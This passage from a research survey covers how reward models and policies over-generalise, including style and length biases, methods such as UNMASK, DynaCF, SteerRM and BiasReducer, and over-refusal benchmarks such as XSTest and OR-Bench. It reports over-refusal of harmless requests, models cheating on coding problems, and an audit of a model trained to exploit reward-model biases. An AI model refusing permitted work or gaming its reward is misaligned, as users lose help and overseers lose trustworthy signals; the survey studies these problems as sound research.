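$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

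Models with similar averages across these three scores can have opposite strengths. In the original tests, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B both averaged about 65%, but BTRM did much better on Easy pairs and SOLAR did better on Hard ones.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough way to separate style from correctness. Let $c$ be the advantage of a correct answer and $s$ the advantage of a richer style. The log-odds of a right choice are then $c+s$ on Easy pairs and $c-s$ on Hard pairs, so half the sum of the two log-odds gives $c$ and half the difference gives $s$:

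| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness $c$ | Style $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.64 | 0.79 |

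The calculation predicts each Normal score to within four points without using those scores. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests and the last two from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). From the first Skywork model in the table to the last, the advantage of correctness grew by 0.66, while the advantage of style fell by only 0.32. The newer model therefore does better on Hard pairs mainly because it recognises correct answers better, and it still gives the richer style higher scores.

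The best scores are now much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama-3.1-8B. Even with perfect scores on the other pairs, that average requires at least 78.4% on Hard pairs. Size alone does not explain the progress, since an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores 42.1% on Hard pairs in a comparison reproduced by Wang and colleagues, who trained the Gemma reward model described earlier. InternLM2-20B scores 62.8% on Hard pairs in the same comparison but 50.7% in Liu and colleagues' original tests, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

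The benchmark also does not fully control for length. Correct detailed chat answers average 351 tokens and incorrect ones average 406, so a preference for length can affect even the Normal score.

A benchmark is most useful to developers if it predicts how well a policy will perform. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' RM-Bench scores and how well policies trained with those models performed on mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, they used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

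### What a reward model represents

Another approach is to look for named attributes inside the reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to predict labels from the vector that a reward model computes just before its score, without changing the reward model. The labels covered six attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. With two labels per attribute, the classifier averaged 79.6% on the best reward model.

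High probing accuracy suggests that the vector contains information about an attribute, but it doesn't show that the score depends on that attribute. For five of the reward models, probing accuracy on complexity was exactly 90.9%, which could happen if the classifier always chose the most common label, even if the vector contained no information about complexity.

### Searching the data for patterns

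*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does not require naming an attribute beforehand. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. The pipeline repairs faulty code, removes duplicates, and tests whether each pattern occurs with a particular label more often than chance would explain. A pattern must pass this test on one part of the data and again on a separate part.

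The strength of the association is an odds ratio. For preference data, this is the odds that judges prefer a response with the pattern, divided by the odds for a response without it:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(\text{preferred}\mid\text{pattern})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{preferred}\mid\text{no pattern})\,/\,P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{no pattern})}$$

In the example of 1,000 pairs, judges preferred the longer response 740 times and the shorter one 260 times. The odds ratio for being longer is therefore (740/260) / (260/740) = 8.1, although these judges did not care about length. A large odds ratio shows that a pattern is more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, but not that people value the pattern or that a model trained on the data uses it.

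UNMASK has a further stage to test whether a model uses the pattern. It first checks whether the model makes more errors towards the associated label when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right label, and another language model checks the label. For an example $x_j$, its rewritten version $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ and the associated label $k$, the average change in the model's probability is

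$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(k\mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - p(k\mid x_j)\big]$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The full pipeline tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained by supervised learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. UNMASK selected ten patterns in the training data, and the tests confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no confirmed effect on either model, though this test had only 27 rewritten examples. On two sets of film reviews, the selected patterns had average odds ratios of about 5, yet the tests found no sign that BERT used any of the 13 patterns they could check. A pattern's strength in the data is therefore a weak guide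 to whether a model has learned it.

A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the right label. But a single edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

For preference data, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search. They applied it to RewardBench 2, a newer public test for reward models, and did not test any reward model's use of the patterns. The findings include:

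| Subset | Pattern in the response | Outcome it goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase, when the prompt concerns personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic wording | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred | 2.8 |

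The ratio of 161 is easy to over-interpret, because nearly every response with this pattern was preferred and a few counterexamples would change it greatly. The pattern may also be close to the intended rule, since refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often right. Apologetic wording is a better candidate for a proxy, because a good refusal does not need to include "sorry".

In the Focus subset, the better answers tend to be shorter. A reward model with the usual bias towards long answers would do badly there, so the subset could expose that bias.

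### Asking what changed the score

In RewardExplainer, a language model called the explainer reads two responses and names behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then used DPO to train it to favour explanations that passed a test. For each behaviour the explainer named, another language model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.

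On the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes. Even the best explainer's suggestions still need testing, because more than half of them failed at least one test.

To look for general biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They discarded the explanations that failed the tests and grouped the rest into six potential biases:

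- padding an answer with repetition
- using polished or technical wording
- restating details that the user had given
- adding neighbouring topics
- sounding more assertive, for instance by changing "can expect" to "should expect"
- stating precise levels of uncertainty

The reward model's scores cannot show which of its preferences are mistakes, so He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help filter out behaviours that reflect real quality. It is debatable whether some of the remaining behaviours are mistakes. Stating uncertainty, for example, is sometimes part of a good answer.

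They then turned the biases into training data. They took existing preference pairs, added one of the biases to the rejected response, and fine-tuned three reward models on the results. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. The scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, were:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
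|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary pairs alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs had a clearer advantage on another test, JudgeBiasBench, where they raised FsfairX's score by 7.8 points and RM-Mistral-7B's by 5.5, compared with 2.5 and 1.1 for ordinary pairs. On a general test of judgement, the targeted pairs changed scores by less than two points in either direction. These results suggest that the search found real weaknesses, but they do not show how much each of the six biases mattered.

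### Tests for policies

For a policy, the equivalent of a counterfactual pair is a pair of contrast prompts, which look alike but call for different responses. One might ask about killing an enemy in a video game and the other about killing a neighbour. Over-refusal benchmarks, covered later, use many such prompts. Xu's 2026 experiment with shuffled videos applied the same principle to a video model and exposed a shortcut that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

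Contrast prompts require developers to know which distinction the policy might miss. An automated audit tests the policy more broadly by sending it prompts on many unrelated subjects and using another model to score the replies. For example, the EMERGE benchmark (Domingues et al., 2026) detected more discrimination after training on insecure code, an increase that the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment had missed.

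Audits can easily miss rare behaviour. If a policy misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, an audit with 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Access to more than the model's replies helps auditors. In the 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated the model trained to exploit biases in reward models, without knowing its objective. The three teams that also had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

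Developers can also monitor a policy's internal activity during training. They choose a direction $v$ associated with a trait and measure how far the activity on a fixed set of prompts has moved along it by checkpoint $t$:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot\big[h_t(x_i) - h_0(x_i)\big]$$

Here $h_t(x_i)$ is the vector of internal activity on prompt $x_i$, and $h_0(x_i)$ is the same vector before training. If $m_t$ rises before behaviour changes, developers have a warning.

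OpenAI's persona experiments in 2025 suggest that such a warning is possible, because the toxic-persona feature became more active in some models whose misalignment score was still zero. These included models that had learned to cheat on coding problems, so a rise does not always lead to broad misbehaviour. The experiments do not show how early a warning would come within a single training run. Training can also change how a model represents a trait, so a fixed direction may stop measuring it.

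### Cases nobody has written

Every method examines a limited set of cases. Counterfactual pairs and contrast prompts cover only the distinctions that someone thought to test, and RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown formatting. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short piece of code can express, which excludes subtle differences in tone, for example. None of UNMASK's 95 candidates passed on RewardBench 2's subset on following precise instructions, which could mean either that the data had no surface patterns or that the code could not describe them. RewardExplainer can describe only differences that appear in the responses it reads. An audit depends on its prompts and judge, and internal monitoring requires a known direction for the trait.

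The most serious gap is that behavioural tests can't distinguish a coarse rule from the intended one if the two agree in every case anyone has written, however many cases there are. The reward model for the simulated feeding robot came close to this, because almost none of the recorded movements reached the positions where its rule was wrong.

Training a policy exposed that error because training favours whatever behaviour raises the reward. Developers can use a trial run in simulation to look for such errors before deployment. But the trial can find only errors that raise the reward and that the policy can reach, so it would miss a rule that matters only in situations the simulation leaves out.

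## How over-generalisation in reward models is corrected

Developers who find a coarse rule in a reward model can either stop the model from using a proxy, such as length, or teach it the finer distinction that the proxy obscured, such as that between a thorough answer and a padded one. Either change can raise accuracy on conflict pairs. But a model that has only stopped using one proxy is no better at recognising correct answers, and it may rely on another proxy instead.

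Developers can correct over-generalisation by changing the training data, editing the trained model, or collecting more detailed labels. They can also keep several rules that fit the labels and ask people to choose between them.

### What a few conflict pairs change

Without conflict pairs, training in the 1,000-pair example ended with a correctness advantage of $c = 0.22$ and a length advantage of $\ell = 1.98$. Any two advantages that add up to 2.20 would have fitted the labels equally well.

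Suppose a developer adds ten conflict pairs, and judges prefer the correct answer in nine of them. The best fit must now satisfy two conditions:

$$\sigma(c+\ell) = 0.9, \qquad \sigma(c-\ell) = 0.9$$

Ten pairs are enough to reduce a line of equally good solutions to one, $c = 2.20$ and $\ell = 0$. This solution raises the correct answer's chance on conflict pairs from 15% to 90%.

Adding more conflict pairs with the same preference rate would not change this optimum, but the model would reach it sooner. Counting each of the ten pairs ten times cuts the time needed to give length and correctness equal weight from about 85 units to about 8, although a large network might memorise the pairs. A small set of labels is also unreliable. Even if judges prefer the correct answer 90% of the time, there is a 7% chance that they will prefer it in seven or fewer of the ten pairs. With exactly seven,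 the optimum would be $c = 1.52$ and $\ell = 0.67$.

Developers can get the same result by rewriting answers so that each pair differs only in length or only in correctness. If two equally correct answers of different lengths are labelled a tie, then $\sigma(\ell) = 0.5$, so the length term $\ell$ must be zero. If two answers have the same length but only one is correct, a 90% preference for the correct one requires the correctness term $c$ to be 2.20.

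### Rewriting answers without naming the proxy

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, used both kinds of pair in their method, Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

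Crome makes tied pairs by placing two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score. The developers don't have to name those differences. Before training, they keep mainly the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or scores with low confidence.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. These gains suggest better recognition of quality, but RewardBench is a weak test of whether a reward model has stopped relying on a proxy, because format can reveal the preferred answer in some of its pairs. Training on ties can also leave a length bias in place, because a reward model could learn to ignore length when neither answer is relevant and still favour the longer answer when both are.

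### Changing the weights during training

DynaCF, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on reward models built from Qwen3, uses rewritten answers only to measure how much the model relies on surface features. Simple rules remove formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases from the preferred response while keeping its content. If $m_i$ is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, and $m_{i,k}^{\text{cf}}$ is its lead after rewrite $k$, the pair's sensitivity is

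$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\Big(\big|m_i - m_{i,k}^{\text{cf}}\big| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}\big[m_{i,k}^{\text{cf}}<0\big]\Big)$$

where $K_i$ is the number of rewrites. The second term adds a penalty $\mu$ for each rewrite that scores below the rejected response. The pair's loss then has a weight of $\max(0.1,\, 1-s_i)$.

In the original 1,000 pairs, the length advantage peaked at 0.83. If a rewrite removed the extra length from a preferred correct answer at that point, its lead would fall by 0.83 and the pair's weight would drop to 0.17. A preferred answer with nothing to remove would keep its full weight, so the conflict pairs in which judges chose the shorter correct answer would have more influence. But if the dataset had no conflict pairs, reweighting could not determine whether the model used length or correctness, because every pair's loss would depend only on the sum of the two.

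DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the incorrect answer has the richer style. Accuracy on the Easy split barely changed. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on Hard pairs. Both models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which measure general accuracy, rose slightly or stayed level.

Hard accuracy depended heavily on when the researchers measured sensitivity. Measuring it once, before training, gave 38.5%, below ordinary training. Measuring it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates raised accuracy steadily. Early measurements reduce the weight of the wrong pairs because some of the sensitivity develops only during training.

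### Removing features from a trained model

Developers can also edit a reward model without retraining it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, removed a preference for Markdown formatting using the features of a sparse autoencoder. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. For each feature $j$, they found the average difference in activity between the two versions and how much that difference varied, then calculated

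$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar\mu_j$ is the average difference and $\bar\sigma_j$ its variability, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means the feature responds strongly and consistently to Markdown. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model evaluates a response. Most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers of the network, and some responded to specific symbols, such as the asterisks that mark bold text.

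Across six reward models built on Llama, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs. It fell by 1.0 point on Normal pairs and by 5.1 points on Easy pairs, where formatting had pointed to the right answer.

The previous section's rough calculation separates a reward model's advantage for correctness from its advantage for style. It gives a clear contrast between SteerRM and DynaCF:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness | Style |
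|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Six Llama models, unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Six Llama models, SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Skywork, unedited | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Skywork, average difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | 0.07 | −1.41 |

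DynaCF reduced the effect of style and improved the recognition of correct answers by similar amounts. SteerRM reduced the effect of style more, but slightly worsened the recognition of correct answers. On these figures, SteerRM removes style as a proxy, while DynaCF also teaches the reward model some of the finer distinction between correct and incorrect answers.

The last row shows a cruder edit that Sun and colleagues tried for comparison. They subtracted the whole average difference between formatted and plain responses from the model's internal activity. The edited model had the highest Hard score in the table, but only because it now scored plain answers higher whether or not they were correct.

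Even a selective edit can remove useful information. Sun and colleagues identified formatting features in the Skywork model and removed the same features from Tulu, another reward model. Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. When they instead removed features chosen for Tulu itself, the average rose to 68.1%. The two models have the same Llama base, but their scores seem to depend on these features differently.

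Some biases may not have a small set of features to remove. *One Bias After Another* describes a simpler edit that removes a single direction from the reward model's activations just before it computes the score. This direction is the average difference in activations between responses with and without a given attribute. The edit reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well against sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

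### BiasReducer's three stages

An edit for formatting does little good if a reward model's main bias concerns confidence. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses among edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Its team overlaps with DynaCF's.

In the first stage, BiasReducer learns to detect each attribute in the reward model's internal activity. It learns from measured differences between responses, such as word counts, and for most attributes also from rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute.

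The second stage works out how to edit the final layer, which converts the internal activity $h$ into a score using weights $w$. For attribute $a$, BiasReducer finds the direction $C_a$ in which the activity varies with the attribute, then changes the weights to

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer rises or falls with the detected attribute on average. BiasReducer chooses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

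That limit matters because a good reward model's scores can legitimately vary with length. In the original 1,000 pairs, correct answers are usually longer, so even the ideal weights, $c = 2.20$ and $\ell = 0$, produce scores that tend to rise with length. If the features have equal scales, a full edit for length would change these weights to $c = 1.62$ and $\ell = -0.97$. The model's probability for the correct answer would rise from 90% to 93% on conflict pairs but fall from 90% to 66% on the rest.

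In the third stage, BiasReducer examines responses from a new dataset without data on which ones people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly they correlate with the scores and by how much each edit would change those scores. It then applies up to four edits, with the same two-point limit on their combined drop in performance.

Average accuracy across five reward models rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, 18.0 points on a set of human preferences called Arena-StyleConflict, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning the models on augmented preference data instead raised accuracy by 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points, respectively.

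These results do not show that the models learned a finer distinction. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. A model that penalises rich style would also have an advantage on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. For one reward model, a single edit raised Hard accuracy by 22.8 points at $\lambda = 1$, compared with 9.2 points at the strength that met the accuracy limit. Without that limit, the developers could have raised the Hard score much further, but the model would have predicted ordinary preferences less accurately.

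Results were more encouraging when Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to train two small policies by reinforcement learning. The edit shortened the policies' answers without an obvious loss of substance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 new prompts and found 74% of the Qwen policy's responses unnecessarily long with the original reward model, compared with 58% with the edited one. Average quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For the Llama policy, the share of unnecessarily long responses fell from 70% to 55%, while quality stayed the same.

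### Labels for particular errors

A preference label covers a whole response, so the reward model cannot learn from that label which part was good or bad. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in answers to factual questions. The annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text within sentences, false or unsupported claims by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing complete answers.

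Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning, the policy received a reward at the end of each segment $j$ of an answer:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of the segment. The final term is the usual KL penalty. A false sentence therefore lowers the reward where it appears, even if the rest of the answer is good.

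The reward model for missing information ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. The two models predicted different kinds of labels, so the gap suggests that completeness is easier to judge than overall quality. People rated the policy trained on the three rewards better than one trained on preferences in 30.5% of comparisons and worse in 24.5%. The preference-trained policy also produced more irrelevant or repetitive text than the model it started from, while training on the detailed labels avoided this problem.

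But each reward can still encourage a coarse rule. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of its source passages and its answers became 76% longer. The completeness score rose sharply, while relevance collapsed. The full system worked because the relevance reward penalised the padding that the completeness reward encouraged. Developers had to choose the balance between the two.

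Reward models still need varied data when the labels are more detailed. In the dataset where correct answers are always longer, a model trained to predict "correct" could still use length. Labels for individual sentences help because a long answer can contain both true and false sentences, so the model can compare them within the same answer.

A rubric applies this idea through a list of criteria, and a language model can write the list or check responses against it. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the results for each criterion. Crome shows that automatically written criteria can improve a reward model, although it uses them to create training pairs, not as the reward. When a language model checks the responses, its bias toward a confident or polished style can affect the results for every criterion.

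### Keeping several rules

All these methods assume that somebody knows what to correct, or at least what good answers have in common. In concept extrapolation, an idea from AI alignment research, the learner looks for different rules that explain the labelled data equally well, then searches unlabelled data for cases where those rules give different answers. It can then act in a way that satisfies all the rules or ask a person which is right.

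In one test, the labelled data contained smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. The colour of the bar is much easier for a network to learn than the expression, so ordinary training would probably produce a classifier that used only colour. The algorithm instead separated the colour rule from the expression rule. A person could then show which rule was intended by labelling an image of a smiling face above a blue bar.

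The developers also tested the algorithm on CoinRun, the video game in which agents confused reaching the coin with running to the right. The agent could explore levels with the coin in random places but received no reward there. The baseline was an agent that moved or jumped to the right at random. An ordinary agent did slightly better than this baseline. The improvement was twice as large for an agent that pursued both goals, and more than four times as large for one that received a single answer from a person about which goal was right.

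One judgement may not be enough for preference data, because judges make mistakes. Suppose the learner is choosing between "prefer the correct" and "prefer the longer" in the dataset without conflict pairs, and it finds an unlabelled pair in which the correct answer is shorter. The first rule predicts a 90% chance that a judge will choose the correct answer, and the second predicts 10%. Starting from even odds, one judgement in favour of the correct answer raises the probability of the first rule to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. The learner therefore needs very few labels if it can find pairs on which the rules disagree.

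This approach directly targets the finer distinction, but the published tests involved image classification and a game, not reward models trained on preference pairs. Two rules explained the labels in each test, whereas preferences between long responses might fit thousands of rules, many of which differ in ways that don't matter. The unlabelled data must also contain cases where the important rules give different labels.

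### When another proxy takes over

Removing a known proxy may leave a related one. Suppose correct answers in the dataset without conflict pairs are always longer and more heavily formatted, and each of these features is three times as large as correctness. Training then produces advantages of 1.04 for length, 1.04 for formatting and 0.12 for correctness. If an incorrect answer is longer and more heavily formatted than a correct one, the model gives the correct one a 12% chance of being preferred.

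Editing out length raises the correct answer's chance to only 28%, because formatting still counts for much more than correctness. If the model is instead retrained without the length feature, the chance is only 15%, because the model relies on formatting in place of length and formatting's advantage grows to 1.98. Training the edited model further on the same data would have the same effect. Adding conflict pairs for length would not help either if formatting still accompanied correctness in all of them.

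*One Bias After Another* suggests that this kind of substitution may explain why edits to a single direction fail on complex biases. It also reports a correction for length bias that went too far. For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared incorrect answers averaging 184 words with correct answers that a language model had expanded to 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Yet the rewards of recent models still correlate positively with length overall, so a model can favour length on some prompts and penalise it on others.

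Crome best answers the objection that correcting a reward model requires a complete list of proxies, because it teaches the model which changes should affect quality. Srivastava and colleagues argue that training on a few important attributes reduces sensitivity to a much larger set of irrelevant ones. Some of BiasReducer's results also suggest that reducing one bias can weaken others. An edit aimed at sycophancy improved one Llama-based reward model by 11.0 points on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, which differ in length and formatting. But the same edit made a Mistral model slightly worse, so developers cannot count on this effect.

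A direct test would measure accuracy on attributes the correction did not target. Researchers could correct a reward model using only length and formatting, then test it on conflict pairs for politeness, confident tone and appeals to authority. They would also need pairs where the more polite or confident answer is correct, to detect a model that had simply started penalising those attributes. A control model should receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs, because these alone produced most of RewardExplainer's improvement on one benchmark.

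If accuracy rose on both kinds of pair, the model would have learned something about quality beyond the named proxies. If it stayed the same, the method would have removed only what it targeted. If it fell on the conflict pairs but rose on the others, the model would have come to rely on another proxy.

JudgeBiasBench could already provide part of this test for BiasReducer, because three of its seven categories (authority, sentiment and concreteness) are not among the attributes that BiasReducer edits. However, the published results combine all seven categories into one average.

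## How over-generalisation in policies is corrected

Researchers have tested both the causes of over-generalisation in policies and its repairs mainly on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer can always reduce over-refusal by making a policy refuse fewer requests of every kind, so a repair should be judged by whether the policy gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Most of the experiments below used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs.

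### Harmless requests that look harmful

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions using words typical of harmful requests. The questions fall into ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech and fictional settings. The researchers also made 200 harmful prompts through small edits to the harmless ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". There are fewer harmful prompts because some serve as the contrast for two harmless ones.

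In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. But some refusals mentioned the context that made the request safe. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, the model replied that it could not give advice on killing, "whether in a video game or in real life". The model distinguished the game from real life, but its refusal did not depend on that distinction.

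*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated such prompts automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. The harmful set exposes models that answer everything, but unlike most of XSTest's harmful prompts, its prompts aren't paired one to one with harmless ones.

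The vote misclassifies some harmful prompts as harmless. Cui and colleagues' error rates imply that these could make up as much as 1.8% of the supposedly harmless set. A policy that refused only those prompts would appear to over-refuse at that rate, so differences between over-refusal rates mean little when both are below about 2%.

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, published an audit of more than 20 open-weight models. A language model judged the responses. The table gives some of the results on OR-Bench, including the highest and lowest rates of over-refusal on that benchmark, those of Airavata and Mistral:

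| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

These are older open-weight models, so the rates do not describe the leading commercial systems of 2026.

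In Cui and colleagues' 2024 tests, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. This would be expected if models differed mainly in how readily they refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful answers. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful answers, and a model can respond to a harmful prompt safely without refusing it. Cui and colleagues also used the hard prompts, which they had selected because models refused them.

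Harmful answers are also difficult to measure. Two judge models' estimates of the harmful-answer rate had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.99 for over-refusal. This much noise would hide part of any real relationship between harmful answers and over-refusal. Even so, Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, which a difference in readiness to refuse cannot explain.

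Both benchmarks use single prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations instead. It has 30 scenarios, such as a translation exercise or a world with magic, each with 20 requests that are harmless in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 complied fully with 70% of the first five requests but only 56% of all 20. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier refusals, still in the conversation, led to more refusals later. A policy can therefore pass a test of single prompts and still over-refuse in a long conversation.

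### A moved threshold and a refined boundary

Suppose that a policy refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. One repair makes it less likely to refuse anything:

| Threshold moved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 40% | 13% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 81% |

Another repair changes only its response to harmless requests:

| Boundary refined | Before | After |
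|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 40% | 13% |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 95% |

A benchmark containing only harmless requests would give both repairs the same score, but the measure $D$, introduced earlier for sycophancy, distinguishes them. For refusals, $D$ is the log-odds that the policy refuses a harmful request minus the log-odds that it refuses a harmless one. $D$ stays at about 3.35 after the first repair and rises to about 4.85 after the second.

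Yuan and colleagues tested repairs that leave a model's parameters unchanged. They identified the words in a prompt that had led to a refusal, then either reduced the model's attention to those words or had a language model rephrase the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, reducing attention lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 11.6% to 6.4%, but it also lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 35.0% to 21.5%. $D$ stayed at 1.4, so this repair only moved the refusal threshold.

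Rephrasing lowered the same two rates to 3.2% and 32.0%, which raised $D$ to 2.7. It improved the result by removing misleading words from harmless requests before the model read them, without changing the model or its boundary.

### Harmless cues that trigger refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video has a dishonest aim, but it also contains a polite opening and the ordinary task of making a video. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with any of these parts.

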